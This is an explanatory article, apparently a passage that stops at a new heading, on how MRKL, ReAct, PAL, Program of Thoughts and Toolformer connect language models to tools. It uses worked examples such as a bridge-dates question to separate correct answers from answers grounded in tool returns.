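# Tool use in language models: how MRKL, ReAct, PAL, Toolformer and ToolLLM work, and whether their answers rest on what the tools return

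## Tool calls, and what it means for an answer to be grounded

A large language model is a program that continues text. Tool use connects the model to other programs, so that it can fetch a fact or run a calculation while it composes an answer. A tool is any program outside the model that takes text or data and returns a result, such as a search engine, a calculator, a Python interpreter or an online weather service. Five papers from 2022 and 2023 set out the main ways to make this connection, all with the aim of making models more capable. Whether a model's answers rest on what its tools return is a separate question, and it is harder to test.

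### What a language model does, and where it fell short

Language modelling, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it, is the task of predicting the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. The elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product with one factor per token:

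P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

This procedure has no step for looking something up in a reference work or carrying a digit. The model produces a correct sum only if training has made the right digits the most likely continuation.

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) listed three gaps in what language models could do. A model lacked current information, such as an exchange rate or today's date, because its training text stopped at some point. It had no access to private data, such as a company's client list. It was also bad at arithmetic. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got essentially every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues expected larger models to do better, but never to be as reliable as a pocket calculator from the 1970s.

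They were right, though the margin is now much smaller. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models arithmetic problems that included logarithms and exponents. Without any tools, the models solved 85% of them on average. On factual questions, about two thirds of which have answers that change over time, they averaged 55%. The case for a calculator is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, but the case for a search engine has held up, because training cannot supply information that appears after it ends, such as tomorrow's exchange rate.

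Researchers can steer a model towards a task in several ways. Prompting with examples, also called few-shot prompting, puts a handful of solved problems before the new one without changing the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

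Chain of thought raised accuracy on many tasks, but the model still had to supply the facts and do the arithmetic itself. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) observed in *PAL* that models often split a word problem into the right steps and then miscalculated one of them. When they compared a model's reasoning on the same problems with small and large numbers, it was nearly identical in 16 of the 25 cases they examined, which suggests that the main failure was in the arithmetic rather than in understanding the problem. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) objected in *ReAct* that a chain of thought draws only on the model's internal representations, so an invented fact near the beginning can spoil everything after it.

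### How a tool call works

A tool call is text in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs, called arguments. Software around the model (van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness) recognises the call, runs the tool and pastes the result into the text that the model reads next. That result is called the return.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a tool call. The model is partway through a sentence reporting that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test. Where a percentage would be useful, it writes the word "Calculator", the expression 400 / 1400 and a marker signalling that a result should come next. The software interrupts the model at that marker, does the division and inserts 0.29. The model then continues the sentence with "29%".

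Commercial systems in 2026 work on the same principle, though they package it differently. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, an application first sends the model the user's question and descriptions of the available tools. If the question is about the weather in Paris, the model can reply with a call to a weather tool, with Paris as the location. The application, not the model, then runs the code that gets the weather. It sends a second request containing the original question, the call and the return, say 25 degrees Celsius, and the model either writes the final answer or makes another call. The tool descriptions also reach the model as text and take up space in its input.

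Longer tasks repeat the cycle until the model gives its final answer. In many systems, between calls the model also writes a thought, which is a stretch of reasoning that changes nothing outside the model. The full record of one run is called the transcript.

Some designs pass a tool's output straight to the user. In others, the model writes the final answer, and the tool's output is only more text in its input. A date from a search engine makes some continuations far more likely, but it does not guarantee that the answer will agree with it. The model may well write what it would have written without the search.

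### Right answers and grounded answers

One simple question helps compare the methods: how many years after the Brooklyn Bridge opened did the Golden Gate Bridge open? The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937, so the answer is 54. Finding it requires looking up two dates and subtracting one from the other. But both dates are famous, and a good model can probably answer 54 without tools, so a correct answer reveals little about whether the model relied on them.

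Competence is how often a system completes the task or gives the right answer. Grounding is the degree to which a final answer follows from, and depends on, what the tools returned. Recent papers often use the word "faithfulness" for all or part of grounding, and several of them score it separately from correctness. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering on company documents, points out that a response can stick to the evidence and still be incorrect, or can contain the expected answer alongside claims that no evidence supports.

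Yao and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that wasn't grounded. The question was which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. The model searched for "San Marco" and got an article about a district of Venice. It searched for "About Time" and found no page. It then wrote that About Time is a film from 2013, concluded that San Marco came first, and was marked correct. Neither search returned anything about a board game. A random guess between the two games would have been right half the time.

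How common this is depends on the system and on what one counts. Yao and colleagues read 50 of their method's correct answers and found invented reasoning or facts behind 6% of them. *DiffuseAgent-MI* (2026), a paper on answering questions about images, reports that 27% of a baseline system's numerically correct answers on one test cited the wrong region of the figure. The model may still have taken its number from the right place, but nobody could verify the answer by following the citation.

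Yang and colleagues report the opposite case. Without tools, all 14 models they tested correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. The experimenters then altered the search results to name Albert II instead, and several models changed their answer to Albert II. That answer is false but fully grounded, because it follows from what the tool returned and the models would not have given it otherwise.

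### Four links that can fail

Between a question and a grounded, correct answer there are four links. It helps to name them: the call, the return, support and dependence.

A model has to call the right tool with the right arguments. Suppose a model working on the bridges picks up 1933, the year construction of the Golden Gate Bridge began, and asks a calculator for 1933 − 1883. The calculator correctly returns 50, but the model's answer is wrong because it used the wrong year. Software can check the format of a call but not whether its arguments are the right ones. OpenAI's guide recommends a strict setting that makes arguments reliably fit the declared format, but 1933 fits that format as well as the correct year, 1937. Benchmarks such as *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) therefore compare the calls a model made with the calls it should have made, and score this separately. A model may also make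 cruder errors, such as calling a tool that does not exist or using an irrelevant one as if it fitted the request. Both are forms of tool hallucination, a term that also covers inventing a tool's return.

The tool's result has to be true. A search engine can turn up a page with the wrong year for the Brooklyn Bridge, and a tool that is itself a language model can make things up. The answer can then be wrong even if the model makes no mistake afterwards. In the Laika case, the error was in the tool's result. Under the grading instructions in *ParaAgent* (2026), an agent that accurately reports a wrong tool result has still reported it faithfully.

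An answer is supported when it follows from what the tool returned. The rubric in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a grader check a system's factual claims against its tool outputs. A report that a tool failed counts as grounded if the tool did fail. If a system made no calls but gives detailed facts, those facts count as probably invented. The verdict also depends on how much of the answer is checked. If the model replies "54 years" and adds an unprompted remark about the colour of the Golden Gate Bridge, the core of the answer may have full support while the remark has none. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) therefore grades the claims that make up the answer separately from the explanation around them.

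An answer can also lose its support partway through a run. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of models that search, checks for this in three places: between the reasoning and the query, between the search result and the next piece of reasoning, and between the reasoning and the final answer. The separate checks matter because the last one tests only whether the answer follows from the final block of reasoning. A model that misread a search result and then reasoned correctly from the misreading would pass it. In the San Marco case, the break is easy to locate because neither search result supported the model's conclusion about the games.

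An answer depends on a tool's return if a different return would have led to a different answer. Let A(r) be the answer a model gives after reading the return r. Support means that r backs up A(r). Dependence means that A(r′) differs from A(r), where r′ is the same return with another value in the place that matters. The two are easy to confuse because they look the same in an ordinary transcript. If the calculator returns 54 and the model answers 54, the return fully supports the answer, but the model may have settled on 54 before it made the call. The transcript can't show whether it did, so testing for dependence requires changing the return, for example to 64, and checking whether the answer changes.

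Yang and colleagues do this systematically by taking a genuine return, altering only the content that bears on the answer, and counting how often the altered content appears in the final answer. They count separately the questions that a model gets right without a tool in at least two of three attempts. When the model switches to the altered value on one of those questions, it shows that the return displaced an answer the model could already produce.

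Dependence is desirable, however, only when the calculator works. When it is broken, the better model flags that 64 cannot be right, but a test that rewarded dependence alone would give that model a lower score. A measurement of dependence is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing whether the returned value was true and whether the information available to the model gave good reason to doubt it.

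### The order of the papers

The idea had forerunners. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web by text commands and collect quotations to support its answers. In 2022 TALM, a smaller system, learned to call a tool from a few demonstrations and its own successful attempts. The first of the five papers, dated 3 May 2022, is by Karpas and colleagues at the company AI21 Labs. It describes MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), in which a router sends each question to a specialist module. ReAct, from Princeton and Google, followed in October 2022 and alternates written reasoning with tool calls. In PAL, which came from Carnegie Mellon in November 2022, the model writes a program, and running the program produces the answer. In February 2023 Schick and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published Toolformer, a model that learns from its own trial calls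 when a tool is worth calling. The last of the five, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), appeared in July 2023. It trained a model on calls to real web services, drawn from a collection of 16,464 APIs, which are the fixed interfaces through which programs accept requests and return results.

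## How MRKL and PAL hand the work to a program

In both MRKL and PAL, a language model translates a request in ordinary English into something a conventional program can process, such as 1937 − 1883, and the program computes the result. The model no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it still has to set it up correctly. In MRKL, the program is one of several specialist modules, and a trained component chooses among them. PAL always uses a Python interpreter and relies on examples in the prompt instead of training.

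The idea is older than large language models. Gao and colleagues describe PAL as a very general form of semantic parsing, which converts sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute. Earlier semantic parsers often used small languages designed for a single subject. PAL uses Python, which can express far more and is common in models' training data.

### MRKL's router and its modules

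In Karpas and colleagues' design, a router reads each incoming text and sends it to the module best suited to respond. Some modules are neural, including the large general-purpose language model and smaller models for particular jobs. Others are symbolic, meaning ordinary programs that follow explicit rules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. A module's output can go straight to the user or to another module.

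When no specialist module fits, the router passes the text to the general model. Karpas and colleagues call this a safe fallback. It is safe in the sense that the system should do about as well as the general model alone on a request that nobody built a module for. But the fallback calls no tool, so its answer can't be grounded in a tool's output.

Much of the case for MRKL concerned the cost of training. In 2022 a model fine-tuned for one task usually did better on it than a general model, but fine-tuning and running a separate huge model for every task was impractical. Developers could instead train one model on a hundred or more tasks together, but adding another task then meant retraining on the whole set, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting). In a MRKL system, developers build each module separately, so a new module leaves the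 old ones intact and only the router needs retraining. Karpas and colleagues present this as a guarantee that existing abilities will not suffer, which seems too strong. A retrained router could start sending old questions to the new module, and the system would then get worse at them.

The remaining benefits on their list are access to current information, access to private data, splitting a compound question among several modules, and interpretability. By interpretability they mean that a call to a module supplies a reason for the output, as in "1+1=2 because the calculator said so". This is useful because anyone can inspect the calculator's input, but the reason explains only the computation. If the user had asked for 1 + 2 and the router had passed on 1 + 1, the same explanation would accompany a wrong answer.

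AI21 Labs built a commercial system, Jurassic-X, on this design. *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes its parts. The router was a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. A second transformer reworded inputs to suit the chosen module. For a factual question, one component found relevant Wikipedia articles and another picked out passages. Jurassic-1, the company's general language model, then read the passages along with the question and wrote the answer. Jurassic-1 could misread a passage, so answers based on Wikipedia were less reliable than the calculator's exact results.

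Plushcap's *Jurassic-X*, a summary of an AI21 Labs post about the system, gives the example of a question about green energy companies' share prices, which took several modules to answer. The system fetched data from Wikipedia, took last month's dates from a calendar and looked up the prices in a database. It then used a calculator to find the largest increase and a language model to put the answer into words.

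Karpas and colleagues do not explain how the router should choose among modules, which they call an interesting challenge and leave for "a separate discussion". This is a large gap, because even an excellent calculator can't help with a question the router doesn't send to it. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reported that by August 2025 the Jurassic models were outdated and AI21 was offering Maestro, a planning system for agents.

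### Getting exact arguments out of free wording

Karpas and colleagues do discuss one technical problem at length, which is how to extract arguments. A neural module accepts any text, so the router can forward the question as it is. A calculator accepts only numbers and operators, so the router has to find them in the user's sentence. The number may appear as "12", "twelve" or "a dozen". The operation may not be stated at all. "I lost one ball" and "One ball was taken from me" both call for subtracting one, but the router has to infer that from the meaning of "lost" and "taken". It has to be trained to extract arguments reliably, which Karpas and colleagues acknowledge takes extra work but consider often manageable.

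The MRKL paper worked this out for basic arithmetic. With ten examples in its prompt, the existing model could often extract the right expression, but not reliably enough for a commercial product. The paper therefore used training problems generated from templates. Each operation had five phrasings, from "How much is {x} plus {y}?" to the unfinished sentence "The sum of {x} and {y} is". The numbers had one to nine digits and appeared as either figures or words. Some problems had one operation, while those with two covered 29 formulas, including different bracket placements, each with its own wording.

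The model in these experiments was J1-large, a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Karpas and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and used prompt-tuning, which places a few artificial tokens, ten in this case, in front of the input. Each of these tokens is a list of numbers rather than a word, and training adjusts the numbers until the model produces the desired output. The method fits the MRKL design well because one copy of a large model can handle many tasks, with a different short prefix for each.

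Since the calculator did the sums, every wrong answer came from a wrong number or a wrong operation in the call. The experiments therefore test only the first of the four links, the call. After training on just single-digit additions, the model handled nine-digit additions without error. It could do this because it had to copy the numbers, not add them, and copying long numbers is much easier.

The wording of the problems caused more errors than the size of the numbers. A model trained on numbers written as digits extracted only about 16% of problems correctly when the numbers were written as words, although training on words transferred almost perfectly to digits. Another model, trained on single operations, solved most two-operation problems but got only 1% right on questions of the form "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" Prompt-tuning on suitable examples helped a great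 deal, reaching 98% on additions of nine-digit numbers written as words, while an ordinary prompt with ten examples produced no correct answers.

However, all the templates name the operation explicitly. None is a story about lost balls, like the example Karpas and colleagues used to explain why extraction is hard. Their stated aim was only to extract simple expressions reliably. Every test input was also an arithmetic problem, so choosing whether to use the calculator was never part of the test.

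### How PAL turns a word problem into a program

PAL takes on the story problems, and it does so without training. It relies on few-shot prompting, but where a chain-of-thought example ends with the answer, Gao and colleagues leave the answer out, because they do not want the model to produce one. The prompt is a sequence of pairs followed by the new question:

(x₁, t₁), (x₂, t₂), …, (xₖ, tₖ), x

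Here each xᵢ is an example question and each tᵢ is a series of steps in English, Python or both. The model continues the text with steps t for the new question x. Software passes t to the Python interpreter, and the program's output is the answer.

The English goes into comments, lines beginning with a "#" that the interpreter skips. The variables have descriptive names, such as `num_apples_in_basket`, to tie each number to the thing it counts. These names are there to help the model, since Python would accept any others. Most experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and the prompt for mathematics contained eight solved problems.

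Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a bakery. The bakers made 200 loaves on Monday. They sold 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returned 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves did they have left?

The model's program begins with a remark in English that the bakers started with 200 loaves. The first line of code, `loaves_baked = 200`, stores that number under a name. After a remark about the sales come `loaves_sold_morning = 93` and, on the next line, `loaves_sold_afternoon = 39`. The returned loaves get the line `loaves_returned = 6`. So far nothing has been worked out: the model has copied four numbers from the question and labelled them. The last line sets out how they combine:

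`answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned`

The model's part ends there. The interpreter runs the program from top to bottom, and printing `answer` gives 74.

With chain of thought, the model answered 62 to the same problem. It wrote 200 − 132 − 6, which does equal 62, but it should have added the 6 returned loaves instead of subtracting them. A calculator would have given the same wrong answer. With PAL, the model reached 74 because it put a plus sign in its program, and the interpreter played no part in that choice. Perhaps a name like `loaves_returned` makes the right sign easier to choose, but one example can't settle that. PAL's main purpose is to take arithmetic away from the model, and this example doesn't show the benefit of doing so.

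In the experiments, the interpreter ran once, after the model had finished writing. Gao and colleagues mention that software could instead run the program piece by piece and give the model each result before it writes the next piece, but they used a single run for simplicity. With a single run, the model cannot replace the interpreter's answer with its own, or fix the program when the result is absurd, such as a negative number of loaves.

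Two further examples show how much of the work the model still does. In one, the question lists vegetables, furniture and kitchen appliances, including two potatoes, a cabbage and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program lists the five kinds of vegetable with their quantities and adds them up to get 7. Python does the addition, but the model decided which items were vegetables when it wrote the program.

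In the other, Jane was born on the last day of February 2001 and turns 16 today, and the question asks for the date 24 hours later. Chain of thought produced 29 February 2017, a date that never existed. PAL's program starts from 28 February 2001 and uses Python's calendar functions to add 16 years and 24 hours, which gives 1 March 2017. Here the program does supply one fact, the length of February 2017, but the model still had to know that February 2001 ended on the 28th.

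### Program of Thoughts

In the same month as PAL, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, which describes a very similar method in which a model writes Python and an interpreter runs it. The two methods scored within a point of each other on four of the six sets of maths problems used to test both, and Program of Thoughts scored about six points higher on the other two. Gao and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues chose their prompt examples separately for each benchmark, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

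Chen and colleagues give repetition as another reason for using programs. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time and has to do 50 in a row, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A Python loop can do the same task in a few lines, however many additions there are.

They also let the program solve equations. The bakery program calculates forwards from known numbers to an unknown one, but some problems are easier to state as an equation than to calculate step by step. In one example the unknown is an interest rate. The model names it `interest_rate`, writes an equation for how the savings grow, and calls SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve it. The model has to write the equation correctly but doesn't have to rearrange it.

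Program of Thoughts also works from an instruction alone, without solved examples. In that version the model tended to write its reasoning as comments and neglect the code, in effect reverting to chain of thought. Chen and colleagues countered this by making "#", which starts a comment, slightly less probable at each step. PAL used comments by design, and its solved examples showed the model that code had to follow them.

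On one benchmark, AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the program's output is not always the final answer. One question asks when two trains will meet. The program returns 2.05, meaning 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times. The software therefore gives the model the question again along with the 2.05, and the model converts it to 1:03 p.m. and picks an option. This makes the method more flexible, but it also means the model can pick the wrong option even when the program returns the correct value.

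Running code written by a model is riskier than using a calculator, because Python can delete files as well as add numbers. Chen and colleagues addressed this risk by letting the model's programs load only approved modules. They acknowledge that such a broad restriction could cause problems on tasks other than mathematics.

They examined 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of the cases the program had the right logic but the wrong values in its variables. In 33% the values were right and the logic wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the last 5% to be correct answers that had been marked wrong. So more than 60% of these failures involved wrong numbers, even though the model had been given the right ones. Argument extraction, the difficulty that Karpas and colleagues had singled out, was still a problem, in a harder form than their templates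 had tested.

### The bridge question in both designs

The question about the Golden Gate and Brooklyn bridges adds another difficulty, because it contains no numbers at all. What follows is an illustration, not an experiment from either paper. Given the question, a model using PAL might write this program:

```python
# The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883.
brooklyn_opened = 1883
# The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937.
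golden_gate_opened = 1937
answer = golden_gate_opened - brooklyn_opened
```

The interpreter returns 54, and the final answer depends on that result. The subtraction is exact, but both dates come from the model's memory, as they would in a chain of thought, rather than from a tool. If the model misremembers either date, the program still runs without an error and returns a wrong number. Neatly written code may even make the dates look more trustworthy than they are, since nothing in it distinguishes a number copied from a question from one the model recalled.

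To fix this, the program could call a search function for each date instead of using fixed numbers, or the software could run the program in stages so that the model reads a search result before it writes the subtraction. The PAL experiments did neither, since their only tool was Python. A lookup also brings back the risk of retrieving the wrong page or misreading a result.

A MRKL system already has a component for the lookup. The router would have to split the question into three parts: when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the difference between the two years. In a system like Jurassic-X, the first two parts would go to the Wikipedia component, where the general model would read the passages and write a year for each bridge. The router would then extract both years, put them in the right order and send 1937 − 1883 to the calculator.

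If every step works, each date has a source that a user can check, which PAL's program does not offer. But MRKL takes more steps than PAL, and Karpas and colleagues tested only the last one, extracting numbers for the calculator. The general model could mistakenly take 1933, the year construction began, from a passage that also gives the year of opening. Or the router might fail to split the question and send it whole to the general model as a fallback, which would probably still answer 54, but from memory.

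## How Toolformer learns when to call a tool

In Toolformer, the model decides partway through a text whether to call a tool, which one to call and what arguments to give it. MRKL, by contrast, needs a router to choose a module, and PAL runs Python on every question. Schick and colleagues wanted the model to learn to make these decisions without large amounts of human annotation, partly because annotation is expensive and partly because the calls people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. They had the model insert possible calls into ordinary web pages, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words on the page easier for the model to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the pages with those calls included.

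The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the pages came from CCNet, a large collection of web text.

### Inserting calls into web pages

Each tool has its own prompt, with an instruction and a handful of annotated examples. One example for the question-answering tool is a sentence about Joe Biden's birth in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The annotated copy has the call "Where was Joe Biden born?" just before "Scranton" and "In which state is Scranton?" just before "Pennsylvania". The prompt ends with the web text, and the model then writes a copy of it with calls added.

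Call the tokens of the web text x₁, …, xₙ. A call begins with a special marker, and at each position i the software reads off pᵢ, the probability that the model would write this marker there:

pᵢ = p(marker | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Toolformer keeps the positions where pᵢ is above a sampling threshold, τ_s, which was normally 0.05. If more than five positions pass, it keeps the five with the highest pᵢ. The model then writes up to five calls at each position. The calculator and the translation tool suited only a small share of the pages, so for those tools Schick and colleagues lowered τ_s to 0 and allowed up to 20 positions, with up to ten calls at each.

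The prompt contains the whole text, so the model can insert a tool call whose result is the very next word. When the model writes its own text, it cannot see the next word in advance. Schick and colleagues addressed one effect of showing the model the whole text by removing translation calls whose input appeared only after the call.

### The five tools

The software then runs all the calls. The question-answering tool is Atlas, a language model that looks up documents to answer simple factual questions. The search engine returns short passages from Wikipedia, and the model must find the relevant part itself. The calculator handles only the four basic arithmetic operations and rounds to two decimal places. The translation tool is another neural network, which translates a phrase from any of 200 languages into English. The calendar takes no input and returns the current date.

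The current date would be no help for an old web page, so Schick and colleagues had the calendar return a date taken from the page's address. Only about 18% of pages had a date there. They also chose in advance which pages to try the calculator on, looking for signs of arithmetic such as three nearby numbers, one of which results from combining the other two, or a phrase like "total of" followed by a number. People had therefore narrowed down where Toolformer would try calls before it selected which ones to keep.

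### The filter

Most of the candidate calls are useless, and the filter has to find the exceptions. Take a call c at position i that produced the return r. The filter measures how badly the model predicts the text from position i onwards, using a weighted loss:

L(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · ln p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, …, n

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, ln is the natural logarithm, and z is extra text that the software puts in front of the page. The loss is higher when the actual tokens are less probable. The weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … are proportional to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and are zero after that, so only the next five tokens count. Dividing the weights by their sum, 3, makes them add up to 1, so the next token has a weight of one third.

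The filter computes this loss with three different texts as z: nothing at all, the call alone, and the call with its return.

L⁺ = L(call with return)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without return)

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f, where τ_f is the filtering threshold. Schick and colleagues set it to 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translation tool. Taking the smaller of the two losses makes the filter stricter. A question such as "In which state is Scranton?" can make "Pennsylvania" more likely even without an answer, and the filter doesn't count that part of the improvement.

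During this test, Toolformer puts the call at the start of the text instead of at position i. GPT-J had not yet trained on text containing calls, so a call in the middle of a sentence would itself have made the following words harder to predict.

### A worked example

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937, a gap of 54 years." Just before "54", the model proposes the call Calculator(1937 − 1883), which returns 54. The probabilities that follow are invented. Without a call, the model gives "54" a probability of 0.05, and the call without its return leaves this unchanged. With the return, the probability rises to 0.6. No other token becomes more or less likely, so the other terms cancel:

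L⁻ − L⁺ = (1/3) · (ln 0.6 − ln 0.05) = (1/3) · ln 12 ≈ 0.83

The call passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would fail the default of 1.0. Even if the return had raised this token's probability from 0.05 to 1, the gain would have been (1/3) · ln 20, which is just under 1.0. At the default threshold, a call that helps predict only the next token is therefore kept only if the model had given that token less than about a 5% chance. Otherwise the return has to help predict several tokens, as it might when the answer is a long name.

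Small changes to the example would make the call fail the filter. If the expression 1937 − 1883 alone had raised the probability of "54" to 0.2, the gain from the return would be (1/3) · ln 3, or about 0.37. If the call had come two tokens earlier, before "gap", the weight on "54" would be 0.2 instead of one third, and the gain would be 0.497, just too small. The weights fall with distance to keep calls close to where their returns are useful.

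### What the filter rewards

The filter favours returns that make an existing text easier to predict, whether or not the text or the return is true. Suppose a web page misprints the opening year of the Brooklyn Bridge as 1833. If a tool correctly returned 1883, the misprint would probably become harder to predict and the filter would reject the call, but it could accept a call that returned 1833. Agreement with the page therefore doesn't verify the return, though it is some evidence that the call was useful, since web pages presumably get such facts right more often than wrong.

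The scores that Schick and colleagues report for individual calls mostly look sensible. The highest, 5.49, was for a Wikipedia search about a stained-glass war memorial. The search returned a passage naming Sir Richard Assheton, and the original text continued with his name. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08 because the answer, 6,853 km, matched the figure in the text. The filter also rejected a misuse of the calculator. A medical text mentioned 85 patients, followed by "23%" in brackets, and the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was unrelated to the text that followed, and the call scored −0.02.

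But one irrelevant search scored well. On a page with the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got a passage about a 1971 hit single called "Fast Train". The passage had no information about the page, but it made the following words easier to predict, and the call scored 0.92. That passes a threshold of 0.5 but not the 1.0 that Schick and colleagues used for searches. They also judged a calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" to be useful, but it scored only 0.33.

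Toolformer suggests that a few irrelevant tool returns in the training data may help, because they teach the model not to follow every return blindly. This is plausible, but it does not come from an experiment. Including them also means that the training examples conflict, since most teach the model to use the return and a few teach it to disregard it.

The filter resembles a test of whether the model depends on a tool's result, since it measures what changes when the model has that result. However, it scores words from a web page rather than from the model's own answer, and it does so before fine-tuning. The filter also does not run when the model is in use, so if the finished model makes a useless call, the result stays in its input.

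### Which calls survived

The number of examples left after filtering varied greatly from tool to tool. Schick and colleagues calculated the counts below for three thresholds.

| Tool | Threshold used | Examples at 0.5 | Examples at 1.0 | Examples at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 1.0 | 207,241 | 60,974 | 13,944 |
| Calendar | 1.0 | 61,811 | 20,587 | 3,007 |
| Question answering | 1.0 | 51,987 | 18,526 | 5,135 |
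| Calculator | 0.5 | 3,680 | 994 | 138 |
| Translation | 0.5 | 3,156 | 1,034 | 229 |

Even with the lower threshold, the calculator had about one example for every 17 from Wikipedia search. Schick and colleagues had to process more than a million documents to get these few thousand calculator calls. They suggest that repeating the whole procedure with the improved model might help, but they did not try it.

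### Fine-tuning and pausing for a return

The software inserts each surviving call and its return at position i, between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, and drops pages on which no call survived. GPT-J then trains on the remaining pages in the usual way, by predicting each next token. Apart from the inserted calls and returns, the pages are unchanged, which is meant to preserve the model's general ability with language.

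After this training, the model needs no examples of calls in its prompt. Whenever it writes the arrow that comes before a tool's result, the software pauses it and runs the tool, as in the earlier example of the 400 participants. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. In these evaluations, Schick and colleagues let the model start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, and they allowed only one call per input so that it could not get stuck making calls without ever answering.

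### The bridge question with one call

With a single call, Toolformer can't get all the parts of the bridge question from tools. If it looks up the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge, it has to supply the Brooklyn Bridge's year from memory and do the subtraction itself. If it uses the calculator, both years come from memory, as in PAL's program. It could also pass the whole question to Atlas, but then another language model has to combine the dates, and Atlas was included to answer simple factual questions.

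Lifting the limit would not be enough to answer the bridge question, which requires using the results of two lookups in a calculation. Schick and colleagues generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training pages contain no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. The model also can't search again with better words or look through further results if a search for "Golden Gate" returns a passage about the strait instead of the bridge.

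The Toolformer paper lists two other weaknesses. Whether the model makes a call often depends on the exact wording of its input, so it might call a tool for one version of the bridge question and not for another. It also doesn't consider how slow or expensive a call is, because the filter measures only whether the tool's result helps.

### Correct answers in place of web text

Later researchers still trained a model on its own trial calls but changed how they judged the calls. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) puts Toolformer at the start of a line of work that moved on to synthetic examples with automatic checks, and then to reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Toolformer-style self-labelling remains a common source of training data because records of people using tools are expensive to collect.

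In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) removed the annotated examples from the prompt and gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. They replaced web pages with trivia questions and school maths problems with known answers, and kept a transcript if its final answer was correct. Unlike Toolformer's filter, this one checks whether the answer is correct. But it is a weaker test of whether the tool helped, because a transcript like the one about the San Marco board game would pass.

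A model trained only on correct transcripts that included a tool call learned to call tools far more often without becoming more accurate. On the maths problems, its call rate rose from 7% to 75% and its accuracy fell from 64% to 49%. Adding correct answers that used no tool brought the call rate down to 5% and restored the accuracy. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the model trained on this mixture got 35.3% right, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools. It did slightly better on one of the other three test sets and slightly worse on two. The results suggest that a model needs examples of when not to call a tool, which Toolformer got only from the text between its calls.

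*START* (2025) takes a stricter approach with a reasoning model, one that writes long chains of thought. The software inserts hints to use code after words such as "Wait", where the model seems to be doubting its reasoning. The training data comes only from problems that the model failed without tools and solved with the hints. This is close to Toolformer's comparison of L⁻ with L⁺, except that it compares right and wrong answers instead of probabilities.

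Other methods also use probabilities, but measure the probability of a known answer. *CIGPO* (2026) trains a model that reads evidence over several turns. After each turn, it rewards the model by how much the new evidence raised the log-probability of the correct answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses a similar measure, which it credits to earlier work. The subtraction is much like Toolformer's, but the score depends on the correct answer instead of the text of a web page, which may contain errors. But somebody has to supply the correct answers, whereas Toolformer could learn from any web page.

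*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains only the call, one of the four links between a question and a grounded answer, and leaves out tool returns and final answers. One copy of a model invents requests, tools and the correct calls, and a second copy earns rewards for producing matching calls. With no human examples, this raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 24.85 to 47.84 on five tool-calling benchmarks.

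### Training a model to rely on the return

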